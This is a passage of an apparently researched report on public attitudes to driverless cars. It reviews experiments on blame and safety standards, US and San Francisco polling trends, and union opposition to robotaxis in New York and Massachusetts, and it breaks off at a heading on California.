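If overconfidence causes the strict standard, correcting it should make people less strict with machines. Shariff and colleagues tested this online with 1,925 people, telling half of them that most people overrate their own abilities, including their driving. Those who were told this still placed themselves at the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for the others, and they demanded less of human drivers. But they demanded about as much of driverless cars as the others did. So overconfidence may go along with the strict standard for machines without being its main cause.

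In the same experiment, people wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers on average, but they also wanted a hired human driver to be safer than 68 percent. More than half of the extra safety they demanded of the machine, compared with the median driver, was therefore safety they also wanted from a human driver. Surveys that cover only driverless cars exaggerate how differently people treat machines.

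Psychologists call the remaining gap algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does as well as a person or better. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the program do better. Other research suggests that the aversion grows as people have less control over the outcome, so it could be particularly strong for robotaxis. The term fits the findings of Shariff and of Liu that people preferred a human driver to an equally safe machine, but it does little to explain that preference.

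Betrayal aversion, the term Barkenbus used, is the narrower tendency to react especially badly when something meant to protect people harms them instead. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff showed in 2003 that people wanted a company to pay more in punitive damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. They also offered people a choice of two vaccines. One had a 2 percent chance of not working. The other had a 1 percent chance of not working, but also a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself. Many people chose the first, although it left them in more danger overall.

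This supports Barkenbus's warning about overselling the cars, but it doesn't explain why people in Liu's experiments, where nothing had gone wrong, were less willing to ride in an equally safe driverless taxi. Shariff and colleagues conclude that companies may be wrong to emphasise safety so heavily, since even very large promised improvements fail to persuade many people and every crash then looks like a broken promise. But they did not test different ways of advertising the cars, so their conclusion is a reasonable guess from research on other products.

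### Whom do people blame after a crash?

Studies of blame usually give people a short story about a crash and change only who was driving. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two such experiments, with 198 and 317 participants. People blamed driverless cars somewhat more than humans for the same mistakes. They made no allowances for the machine in strange situations, where computers struggle, although the researchers had expected them to.

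Participants thought the driverless car was slightly more likely than the human to make a mistake, so high expectations of machines were not the reason. This fits poorly with betrayal aversion, which depends on disappointed trust. But the participants who trusted driverless cars most blamed them more, as we would expect from betrayal aversion, although trust explained less than 3 percent of the variation in blame.

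Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023), in *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, looked at crashes in which either a pedestrian or the person in the car had to die. The 360 participants in their first experiment judged each action more justifiable when a human had taken it than when a driverless car had, whichever person died. In a second experiment, the researchers named the car Alina and described it as having thoughts, and the gap shrank but did not disappear.

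The newest experiments give more mixed results. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, published in January 2026, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues asked British participants about vehicles that crossed the line in the middle of the road, for example to get past a cyclist or avoid a pedestrian. In one experiment, with 152 people, the line was solid and crossing it was illegal. Participants blamed driverless cars more than human drivers and trusted them less. In another, with 129 people, the line was broken, so drivers could legally cross it if it was safe, and the difference between driverless cars and human drivers depended on how urgent the situation was. The extra blame for machines therefore varies with the circumstances. A company might avoid some of it by keeping its cars strictly within the law, but a car that never crosses a solid line may block an ambulance.

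When a person and a machine share the driving and both make mistakes, people often blame the person more. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described crashes that killed a pedestrian. If only one of the two made a mistake, participants blamed that one, whether human or machine. If both did, they blamed the human about 17 points more on a 100-point scale in the first two experiments (786 and 382 participants), and 3 to 11 points more in three later experiments that changed the story or the questions.

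People also blamed the machine and its maker less when there was a human to blame. In the second experiment, participants gave them a blame score of 76 when the car drove alone, 60 when a human supervised it, and 49 when the human was the main driver and the machine was the backup. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* suggests that people don't yet think of a computer as an agent that can decide freely, so they look for a person to hold responsible.

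Blaming the driver of a partially automated car can be unfair. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) told 250 people about a car that had driven itself for a long time and then suddenly asked the driver to take over. Participants understood that an inattentive driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they still gave the driver most of the blame. Whether the driver had been reading the news or daydreaming made no clear difference. On average, participants blamed the driver 65 points more than the car and 56 points more than the manufacturer.

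Not every study has found this pattern. *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports that people judging partly automated cars were more likely to blame the automation and its maker. Details of the stories may matter more than any general attitude to machines. But if Awad and Beckers are right, the public is likely to be too lenient about faults in driver assistance, because drivers can be blamed instead. Robotaxi companies should expect the harsher treatment that Franklin, Mayer and Zhang found.

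Officials have their own reason to be strict. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* reports that people blamed the government more when a crash was severe. A regulator may be blamed for approving a car that later kills someone, but is unlikely to be blamed for a death that an unapproved car would have prevented.

### Passengers and pedestrians

Most of these experiments cover riding in a driverless car, but many more people will encounter one on the street. In *Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hulse, Xie and Galea (2018) asked British residents to rate the risk to passengers and to pedestrians on a scale from 1 to 7. The sample was 916 people after adjustment to match the country's balance of men and women. Participants rated driverless cars as riskier than human-driven ones for passengers (3.18 against 2.90) but less risky for pedestrians (3.20 against 3.52).

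Hulse and colleagues asked the same people to imagine two situations and did not compare groups of road users. Their study therefore doesn't show that pedestrians and cyclists like driverless cars more than drivers do, although some later papers cite it as evidence of this, including *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026). *Sharing roads with automated vehicles*, a survey of 1,205 people in Queensland, Australia, did compare these groups and found that pedestrians were less willing than drivers or cyclists to share the road with driverless cars. The British result from Hulse and colleagues still suggests that passengers are bothered partly by giving up control, since a pedestrian never had control of the car.

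Rafe and Das used a national survey by the Pew Research Center to test whether people who worry about human drivers would welcome a replacement. Americans who saw more dangerous driving in their area rated AI slightly higher as a driver compared with humans, but they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which lowered their rating and nearly cancelled out the first effect. A single survey can't prove what caused what, but this one gives companies little reason to think that advertising the faults of human drivers will win people over.

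Nearly all of this evidence is about hypothetical cars. *Trust in the wild*, by Guirado, Oum and colleagues, makes the same criticism of research on public acceptance, and reports a survey of 811 people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had ridden in driverless cars or shared the road with them. Stated attitudes may change with such experience, so it would be unwise to permanently require self-driving cars to be four or five times as safe as human drivers.

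### Is the stricter standard a mistake?

A death caused by a human driver is more familiar than one caused by a machine, but the loss to the family is just as great. Suppose 100 people a year die on a city's roads, and driverless cars could take over all the driving and halve that number. If the city waits until the cars are five times as safe as human drivers, 50 more people will die each year it waits.

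This argument is strongest against officials who enforce the stricter standard. Someone who drives home instead of taking a robotaxi bears much of the extra risk personally, and may simply enjoy driving. When a regulator refuses a permit under that standard, the risk also falls on pedestrians the safer cars would have protected, some of whom would have wanted the cars.

But the average human driver may be the wrong comparison. A drunk driver is involved in about 30 percent of American road deaths, so a car that is only slightly safer than average could be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. A careful driver may therefore have good reason to refuse to ride in it. Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) similarly describes human drivers as too low a standard in its headline. A slightly safer car would still make the city as a whole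 safer if it replaced drunk drivers as well as sober ones.

A better reason for strictness is that all the cars in a fleet may run the same software. Suppose each of 20,000 cars has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal fault in a given year. That gives an average of two deaths a year. If the faults are independent, the number in any one year will nearly always be between zero and five. If the cars share a fault that strikes them all at once, there will be 20,000 deaths in one year out of 10,000 and none in the other years.

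Real faults are less extreme, because most appear only in certain conditions and a company can often stop its fleet after the first few crashes. Still, an outage in Wuhan, China, showed that one failure can affect many cars at once. A good safety record is also weak evidence against a rare shared fault, since the fault wouldn't affect the record until it struck. But shared software also lets a company correct a mistake in every car after a single crash, while human drivers go on making the same mistakes.

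Other industries already apply stricter limits to failures that could kill many people. Under European rules, a fault in new railway equipment that could cause a disaster may occur no more than about once in a billion hours of operation. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a fault that threatens only a few people. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* proposes adapting this approach to cars. The approach would justify strict tests for software updates and protection against hackers, but not a rule that driverless cars must have five times fewer ordinary collisions.

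Lack of consent is a less convincing reason for the stricter standard. Pedestrians did not agree to share the street with robotaxis, but they never agreed to share it with drunk drivers either. If Waymo's figure of 93 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians is roughly right, keeping its cars away exposes pedestrians to more danger, also without their consent. Consent matters more if the cars reduce total harm but shift some of it onto particular people. A car could have an excellent average record and still be worse than a human around stopped school buses, which would put children at greater risk while making everyone else safer. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues for this reason that companies need to address such concentrations of risk, and that average safety is too abstract a test.

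Holding someone responsible can also be harder when software is driving. Courts can imprison a reckless driver or take away their licence, and drivers have a reason to be careful because they could die in a crash. That incentive doesn't apply to software, and its mistakes may come from the work of hundreds of engineers. After the Uber crash in Tempe, a prosecutor cleared the company of criminal liability, and the backup driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. If a car has no backup driver, there may be no individual to prosecute.

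Victims may find it easier to get compensation from a robotaxi company than from a human driver, who may have no insurance or may flee the scene. The company is easy to identify, and its cars record what happened. Some carmakers have accepted liability in advance, as Volvo did in 2015 and Audi in 2017, according to news reports cited in *Not in Control, but Liable?*. A legislature could require every operator to do the same, which would deal with part of the problem without delaying the cars' introduction.

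Finally, people may ask for a large margin of safety because they don't believe the company's numbers. Participants in Liu's experiments read that the driverless taxi was as safe as a human driver, but some may have doubted it, and lower trust best explained their reluctance to accept the risk. If a company might be exaggerating, requiring its reported figures to show that its cars are five times as safe as human drivers is a sensible way to make sure they are at least somewhat safer in practice. This reason weakens once outside researchers have confirmed a company's record, as they have for Waymo's injury crashes.

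## Do people come to accept driverless cars once they live with them, and how long does it take?

Most polls show that Americans are only slightly less afraid of driverless cars than they were ten years ago, and some show no change, which suggests that people need more than time to get used to the idea. But almost none of the people polled have ridden in a driverless car. In San Francisco, where residents see the cars every day, support has grown a lot. It is hard to say how much of that growth comes from living with the cars, because the city and its riders were unusual to begin with.

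### National opinion since 2016

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has run the longest series of polls, asking about 1,000 people each time whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In early 2017, 78 percent said yes, the same as the year before, according to Fortune (2017). By that December, the share had fallen to 63 percent. In March 2018, Uber's test car killed the pedestrian in Tempe, and a Tesla using driver assistance crashed fatally in Mountain View, California. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) describes how quickly opinion reversed, with 73 percent afraid that spring. Among millennials, the share rose from 49 to 64 percent, according to The Truth About Cars' *In Wake of Crashes, Public Confidence in Self-driving Cars Pulls a U-Turn*.

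The ten-point rise in fear in 2018 is too large to be chance alone, and the crashes are the obvious explanation. But fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017, when hardly anyone had been in a driverless car. If the December result happened to be unusually low, part of the rise was a return to normal.

The share of Americans afraid of driverless cars was down to 55 percent in 2022, but jumped to 68 percent in 2023 and was still 66 percent in 2024, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*. The AAA published the 2023 figure that March, months before the worst accident involving Cruise in San Francisco, so that accident can't have caused the jump. My Central Oregon's *AAA* reports that 61 percent were afraid in 2025 and 26 percent were unsure. Only 13 percent would trust the car that year, compared with 15 percent in 2022 and 9 percent in 2024, according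 to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*. The recent figures may not be strictly comparable with those of 2018, because some people who would once have said they were afraid may now choose "unsure".

Other national polls don't show a steady rise in acceptance either. In May 2017, 56 percent of 4,135 adults told the Pew Research Center that they would not ride in a self-driving vehicle, according to The Day's *Opinions toward driverless vehicles split in Pew survey*. KPBS (2026) reports that researchers later analysed the answers of 4,631 people to Pew's 2021 survey and found that more than 62 percent "probably or definitely" would not want to. In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults a different question, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?", and 71 percent answered "not too" or "not at all". Because the wording changed, this doesn't prove that reluctance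 has grown since 2021, but it gives little reason to think that reluctance has shrunk.

Gallup kept its wording the same between 2018 and October 2025. Over that period, the share of Americans who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19 to 31 percent, but the share who would own or lease one stayed at 19 percent. The share who thought roads would be safest if all or most cars were driverless fell from 28 to 19 percent, according to James in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*.

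YouGov's polls are a little more encouraging. *Driverless cars face skeptical US public* covers 1,500 adults polled in September 2023, and *Americans warm to driverless cars, though skepticism remains* covers 1,110 polled in late 2024. The latest, *Driverless Cars* (2026), covers 1,112.

| Share of US adults who | September 2023 | Late 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| are worried about driverless cars | 76% | 70% | 69% |
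| would feel unsafe as a passenger in one | 68% | 65% | 61% |
| oppose driverless taxis in their own city or town | 56% | 54% | 51% |

Each poll has a margin of error of three or four points, so a change of less than about five points between two polls may be chance. Worry has clearly fallen since 2023. Opposition has probably fallen too, but support for local driverless taxis barely changed, from 32 percent in late 2024 to 31 percent in May 2026. The people who stopped opposing them mostly became unsure. Enthusiasm fell from 35 percent in late 2024 to 26 percent the following March (YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025)), then rose to 32 percent in May 2026.

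YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' overall impression of Waymo worsened during 2026, while more of them said they would consider using it. Different people may account for the two changes, since each new city gives some residents a reason to consider a ride and others a reason to complain. A person can also think less of the company after reading about its mistakes and still ride with it.

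People outside the United States are also wary of driverless cars. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, a comparison from November 2026, found Britons the most wary, with 73 percent uneasy about them.

### Do driver-assistance systems prepare people for driverless cars?

Barkenbus hoped that drivers who got used to assistance systems would later accept full automation. Automotive Fleet reported that in an early AAA survey, owners of cars with these systems were 75 percent more likely to trust self-driving technology. Neither this survey nor the one Barkenbus cited shows that the systems changed anyone's mind.

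A better test is the later series in AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), which uses a yearly survey of randomly chosen licensed drivers who know at least something about automation. Between 2019 and 2025, these drivers came to trust Level 2 assistance more, and more of them preferred it to other levels. They also became less comfortable with the idea of riding in robotaxis or fully automated private cars, but more comfortable with automated trains.

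The AAA Foundation did not follow the same individuals over time, so some owners may have changed as Barkenbus expected. For drivers as a group, getting used to driver assistance went along with wanting it, but did not lead to wanting driverless cars. Some may see no need for a driverless car once their own car helps with the tiring parts of driving.

### Places with and without robotaxis

People who live near robotaxis view them more favourably. A survey of more than 3,000 consumers, published in January 2026, found that 52 percent of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34 percent elsewhere. Among parents, 30 percent in the service areas would let their children ride in one, compared with 12 percent elsewhere, according to Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*.

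Kothari calls this a case of "seeing is believing", but the two groups may have differed before the cars arrived. Waymo's service areas are urban, and in late 2024 YouGov found that 40 percent of city residents supported local driverless taxis, against 29 percent in suburbs and 24 percent in rural areas. Very few American cities had a driverless taxi service at the time, so most of those city residents had not lived with the cars. Living in a city might therefore explain much of the 18-point gap that Kothari reports. Companies also tend to launch where officials and residents are welcoming, which could explain more of it.

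Regional figures are also ambiguous. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 22 percent of people in the West, where robotaxis are most common, were very worried about driverless cars, compared with 44 percent in the Northeast, where they are rare. But people in the South, which has robotaxis in Austin, Atlanta and Miami, were about as likely to be very worried (33 percent) as people in the Midwest (35 percent).

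Repeated polls in one city avoid the problem of comparing different places, and the best ones are from San Francisco. GrowSF, a local political group that favours robotaxis, asked residents whether they supported letting fully driverless vehicles carry passengers in the city. Support rose from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51 to 29 percent and strong opposition fell from 35 to 16 percent (GrowSF, *Autonomous Vehicle Support*, 2025). The 2025 poll seems to have had about 800 respondents, since 539 were supporters, so sampling error can't explain a change this large.

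GrowSF has an interest in the result, but a newspaper poll also found more support than opposition. The San Francisco Chronicle surveyed 1,077 registered voters in 2026, and 42 percent called self-driving cars "a good thing", 18 percent reacted negatively and 39 percent had mixed feelings, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. The 42 percent is lower than the 67 percent support in GrowSF's poll, but the questions differ, and people with mixed feelings about the cars may still want the city to allow them.

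Both Cruise and Waymo were operating in San Francisco at the time of GrowSF's 2023 poll, but Cruise had left by the 2025 poll. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes the earlier scepticism partly to incidents involving Cruise. Residents may have warmed to driverless cars because they got used to them, or because the company that had caused more trouble was gone. The polls can't separate these explanations, and both are probably true to some extent.

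In Los Angeles, by contrast, most people surveyed still doubted the cars' safety about a year and a half after Waymo opened its service there to everyone. Researchers at the University of Southern California, who surveyed 1,280 county residents between February and May 2026, also found that only 5 percent had recently used a driverless ride-hailing service, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

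Los Angeles County is huge, however, and many residents live nowhere near the service. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven roughly 100 miles for each of San Francisco's 830,000 residents and about 7 for each of the nearly 10 million people in Los Angeles County. The San Francisco figure is somewhat too high because some of the driving took place outside the city, but San Franciscans must still have encountered the cars far more often. If encounters change minds, opinion in Los Angeles has had little chance to change so far.

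### Does riding change people's minds?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. In Pew's 2026 survey, 40 percent of past riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5 percent of everyone else (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports a larger survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, which also counted people who were "somewhat" comfortable. By that measure, 72 percent of past riders were comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 percent of the rest.

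Batur and Pendyala, engineers at Arizona State University, call experience the strongest predictor of comfort with driverless cars. But experience could predict comfort without causing it, because nervous people tend not to book rides. Only 7 percent of adults in their survey had been in a driverless car, and 72 percent of those riders, or 5 percent of all adults, were comfortable riding alone. About 25 percent of all adults were comfortable riding alone, so roughly one in five of them had taken a ride. If those riders had been comfortable all along, the survey would show the same gap between riders and other adults even if no ride had changed anyone's mind.

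The riders' backgrounds suggest that people who were already more comfortable with driverless cars were more likely to try them. Eighteen percent of people with graduate degrees had ridden in one, compared with 3 percent of those with some college or an associate degree. Men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden, and people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely as those over 65. Men, younger people and the highly educated also tend to be more comfortable with driverless cars.

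An uneventful ride probably reassures some people. But so few people have ridden in a driverless car that, even if riding caused the whole difference in comfort between riders and non-riders, it would so far have raised the national share of comfortable people by less than 4 points. National polls may therefore stay almost flat for years while opinion changes in the cities that have the cars.

Most people who live in places with robotaxis don't ride in them. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 19 percent of adults thought their city or town had driverless taxis, but only 3 percent had tried one there. The others encounter the cars on the street. About as many Americans say they would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars (62 percent) as say they would feel unsafe as a passenger (61 percent). Free trial rides would do little to reassure people who object to crossing the street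 near the cars.

In 2021, when companies were testing automated cars in Pittsburgh, the city's transport department surveyed more than 1,200 pedestrians and cyclists, who rated the cars' safety from 1 to 5. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025) reports that, among car owners, those not at all familiar with the technology gave an average rating of 2.8, while those extremely familiar with it gave 4.0. The difference is large, but the survey measured knowledge of the technology rather than encounters on the street, and enthusiasts are more likely to read about it.

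### When familiarity works against acceptance

People who are used to driving can be less willing to let a machine do it. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about AI in vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of every use except weapons, and those who already used ride-hailing apps were more positive about automated vehicles. But people were less willing to let a machine take over a task they were used to doing themselves.

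Horowitz and colleagues sum this up as familiarity breeding "both trust and contempt". The contempt refers to their finding that knowing how to do a job makes people reluctant to delegate it. They did not find that people who saw more driverless cars came to dislike them, since few Americans had seen any by 2020. Ride-hailing customers already let a stranger drive them, so switching to a robotaxi is a smaller change than switching to a driverless private car. This may be one reason robotaxis can fill up in cities while Gallup finds no growth in the number of people who want to own a driverless car.

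The largest international study, *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, 2026), analysed answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries about Level 3 cars, which, unlike driverless cars, still need a driver. The drivers who most wanted to use one were mainly those who expected it to be useful, expected to enjoy it, and thought people important to them would approve. Age, gender and previous experience with driver assistance mattered much less.

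The survey measured intentions rather than behaviour, and it left out people who almost never drive, some of whom would gain most from a robotaxi. Past experience with driver assistance had only a weak effect, which is further evidence against Barkenbus's hope. If other people's approval also matters for robotaxis, it would help to explain why opinion could shift faster in a city where many residents have a friend who uses them.

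### How long does acceptance take?

The AAA's polls give a rough idea of how long a scare lasts. In early 2019, a year after the Tempe crash, more than seven in ten drivers were still afraid, compared with 63 percent before it, according to Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). By 2022 the figure was well below its level before the crash, so the recovery took between one and four years. By 2025, a little more than half of the 2023 jump in fear had reversed. Both episodes suggest that national opinion takes years to recover, though people may have forgotten the bad news rather than grown used to the cars.

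Accidents and breakdowns may reduce support less in a city that already has driverless cars. Support in San Francisco rose during a period that included Cruise's worst accident. In December 2025 a power cut left more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections and in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. In a 2026 Chronicle poll, far more voters still called the cars a good thing than a bad one. The Chronicle had not polled voters just before the power cut, so support could have dipped and partly recovered. A traffic jam is also much less shocking than a death, so voters might react differently to a fatal crash.

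Most San Franciscans supported driverless cars within two years of Waymo's commercial launch, which City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Welcomes Autonomous Vehicles to Market Street* dates to 2023. Cruise had begun charging for driverless rides in 2022, so residents had lived with a driverless service for about three years when GrowSF found 67 percent in favour. If support grew at a steady rate between the two polls, it passed half in spring 2024, but nobody measured it then.

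In a dense, well-educated city that was nearly evenly divided at the start, most people will probably accept driverless cars after one to three years of frequent contact. This estimate rests on two polls by one group with a stake in the issue, and it could be badly wrong for other places. Los Angeles County was still mostly sceptical after a year and a half. A city with hard winters might take longer, because a survey of 666 adults by DHM Research in April 2026 found people least comfortable with driverless cars in snow and ice, as Neiss reports. Some suburbs with few driverless cars may never reach majority acceptance.

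There is stronger evidence that waiting alone does little to increase acceptance. Americans without robotaxis nearby have had about ten years to get used to the idea, yet national polls have moved only slightly, and not always toward acceptance. Postponing a launch to let residents prepare will probably not change their views much. But none of this shows that adding cars as fast as possible is best, because San Francisco's fleet grew over several years and no similar city took on the same number at once.

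Even when most people support self-driving cars, they may still want stricter rules for the companies that run them. A poll in Texas, where several companies run robotaxis, found that residents supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies (Ardary, 2026, *Poll*). Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and past riders wanted this as much as everyone else.

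### Would companies win more trust by promising less?

Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher, thinks people accept a technology more readily when they understand its limits, and that companies would be trusted more if they were franker about what their cars can't do. He told Sataua that companies should stop presenting driverless cars as a finished product and be open about the remote staff who help when a car gets into difficulty.

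There is some reason to believe him. The research on betrayal aversion suggests that a failure hurts more when people relied on a promise of safety. The industry's early promises also did little to build trust, although many people believed its timetable. In the AAA's 2019 survey, 55 percent of people believed that most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029, but only 19 percent would have been comfortable putting their family in one, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

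But better understanding hasn't brought more confidence so far. In an index by the research firm J.D. Power and a consortium at MIT, the share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43 to 58 percent in two years. Confidence in automated vehicles stayed at 39 out of 100, as Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* reports. This shows only that one kind of information had little effect, since knowing a definition is different from hearing a company admit its weaknesses.

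Good news about safety hasn't persuaded many people either. Waymo had been publishing favourable comparisons with human drivers for some time when YouGov asked people in May 2026 whether a driverless car or one driven by an average person was safer to ride in. Only 7 percent chose the driverless car, while 65 percent chose the one with a human driver. When the same people picked advantages of driverless taxis from a list, 45 percent chose not having to tip and 40 percent chose availability at all hours, but only 17 percent chose fewer accidents.

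In San Francisco, by contrast, supporters who explained their view to GrowSF in their own words most often said the cars were safer than human drivers (30 percent), while 9 percent mentioned convenience or availability. These answers came only from supporters, so they can't be compared directly with YouGov's national sample. Still, they fit the idea that watching the cars drive for a while convinces people of their safety more than reading a company's figures does.

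None of these surveys tests Reimer's advice directly. A company could test it by telling some new customers plainly what the cars get wrong, showing others the usual advertising, and comparing how many in each group were still riding after their first bad trip. Frankness might well put some people off at the start. It would be worthwhile only if the customers who stayed were less likely to leave, or to call for restrictions, when a car made a mistake they had been told to expect.

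## Who opposes driverless cars, and what have they won?

Professional drivers try to stop driverless cars because they expect to lose their income. They and their unions have helped to keep robotaxis out of New York and Massachusetts, but have had much less success in California. Most Americans who tell pollsters they worry about driverless cars never do anything to stop them.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a large one whose members each have little at stake. By Waymo's figures, its cars avoid one injury crash for about every 320,000 miles they drive. If a robotaxi replaces a driver who covers 40,000 miles a year, the driver loses their livelihood immediately, and the change prevents about one injury crash every eight years. The driver knows about the loss and may belong to a union that can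 fight it, but the people spared a crash never find out, so nobody can organise them.

Olson's argument suggests that companies and drivers will do most of the fighting, while the people whom the cars would protect stay out of it. It doesn't imply that drivers will always win, because robotaxi companies are an even smaller group with even more at stake. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, according to the policy journal Vital City.

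### How New York turned Waymo away

New York State requires a human driver in every car. In August 2025, under Mayor Eric Adams, New York City let Waymo test eight cars in Downtown Brooklyn and in Manhattan south of 112th Street, each with a trained specialist at the wheel. The city later extended the permit to the end of March 2026, leaving the next decision to a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Route Fifty's *Could self-driving cars be on a collision course with Zohran Mamdani?* (2025) pointed out that he had once joined taxi workers in a hunger strike for debt relief.

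Those debts dated from the last time a new technology disrupted the trade. Every yellow cab needs a medallion, a permit that the city issues in limited numbers. Before Uber and Lyft arrived, medallions sold for more than $1 million. Their value then fell below $200,000, which left many drivers with loans they couldn't repay, and several killed themselves. The city agreed to back cheaper loans only in 2021, the year of the hunger strike.

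In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting places outside New York City opt in to robotaxi pilots. The state would set the terms, and each company would pay a $1 million fee. Labour unions and the Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' group that Uber supports, objected. Hochul withdrew the plan on February 19. Her spokesperson said that "the support was not there", according to Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026).

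There had been no great public outcry. Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) quotes a political strategist who was surprised that Hochul dropped the plan so early in the budget process. An assembly member who wanted to ban robotaxis said her colleagues had not yet met to discuss it. This fits Olson's argument, because a few organised groups seem to have stopped the plan in private conversations. Most of the drivers with something to lose work in New York City, which the plan excluded. Upstate business groups and disability advocates had wanted the cars because their areas have little public transport.

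Waymo's New York City and state testing permits expired on March 31. The company had reported no collisions. A city spokesperson told THE CITY that decisions about driverless cars would "center workers and their well-being" (*Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire*, 2026). The Transport Workers Union, which had called for an end to the tests, says in its *Transportation Technology Newsletter* that the city refused to renew. But NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City* lists a state permit as a condition for testing, so the city could not have continued the pilot alone.

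Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, credits the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions with the defeat. But Waymo has not given up. It spent $1.1 million on lobbying in New York in the first half of 2026, according to Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying*. Uber spent $10.3 million, but most of that went to a campaign on car insurance, so these totals don't show how much each company spent on robotaxis. In September a Waymo-backed group began campaigning for the cars as a traffic safety measure, with a former state motor vehicles commissioner among its supporters (Jefferson (2026), in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

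A safety dispute that summer changed fewer minds than it might have. In July, a Hunter College research programme led by Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. Waymo found serious errors, and the researchers retracted the claim. Their revised report found that Waymo had 62 percent fewer injury crashes and 87 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the city's taxi and ride-hailing drivers. Waymo's record comes from other cities, so it does not prove how safe its cars would be in Manhattan. *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) reports that Schwartz had felt completely safe in a Waymo and expected the cars to become clearly safer than professional drivers, but still worried about what would happen when ten companies wanted to enter the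 market.

New York had only eight self-driving cars, each with a person at the wheel, so the opposition there counts against the idea that people mainly object to the speed of a rollout. But the drivers who opposed them were also reacting to Uber, which had filled the streets with cars within a few years, and Schwartz wants to avoid a repeat of that. Uber's rapid growth may have made New Yorkers resist self-driving cars no matter how slowly they are introduced.

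### Massachusetts and Seattle

Waymo mapped Boston's streets in 2025. Members of the city council responded by proposing to require a human operator in every driverless car and to study the effect on jobs. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Stopped Testing Robotaxis In New York City, So What Now?* says Boston rejected the company over concerns about job security and the cars' trouble with winter weather.

The state made the more important decision in spring 2026, when Governor Maura Healey's office dropped the idea of legalising robotaxis through the Mass Wins Act, an economic development bill. It did so after officials met labour leaders, including some from a new union that represents more than 70,000 ride-hailing drivers, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*. That title may overstate the union's influence, because the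 account comes from a newspaper report of the meeting, and the official who held the meeting said only that the state was listening to labour, employers and communities.

Opponents were still campaigning in October, when Petersen (2026), in *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*, reported a rally in neighbouring Cambridge. Several groups warned the city's Transportation Committee about the risks to safety and the local economy. A hearing doesn't restrict the cars by itself, but opponents in Massachusetts don't need a new restriction as long as the state passes no law allowing them.

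Seattle's drivers are well organised too, and Washington State has guaranteed them minimum pay since 2023. Waymo still began driving in Seattle in 2025, with people at the wheel, and in April 2026 *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (Zipper, 2026) listed the city among those where robotaxi companies planned to expand. Well-organised drivers may delay a launch, but they don't seem to stop companies from trying.

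### Why California's opponents have won less

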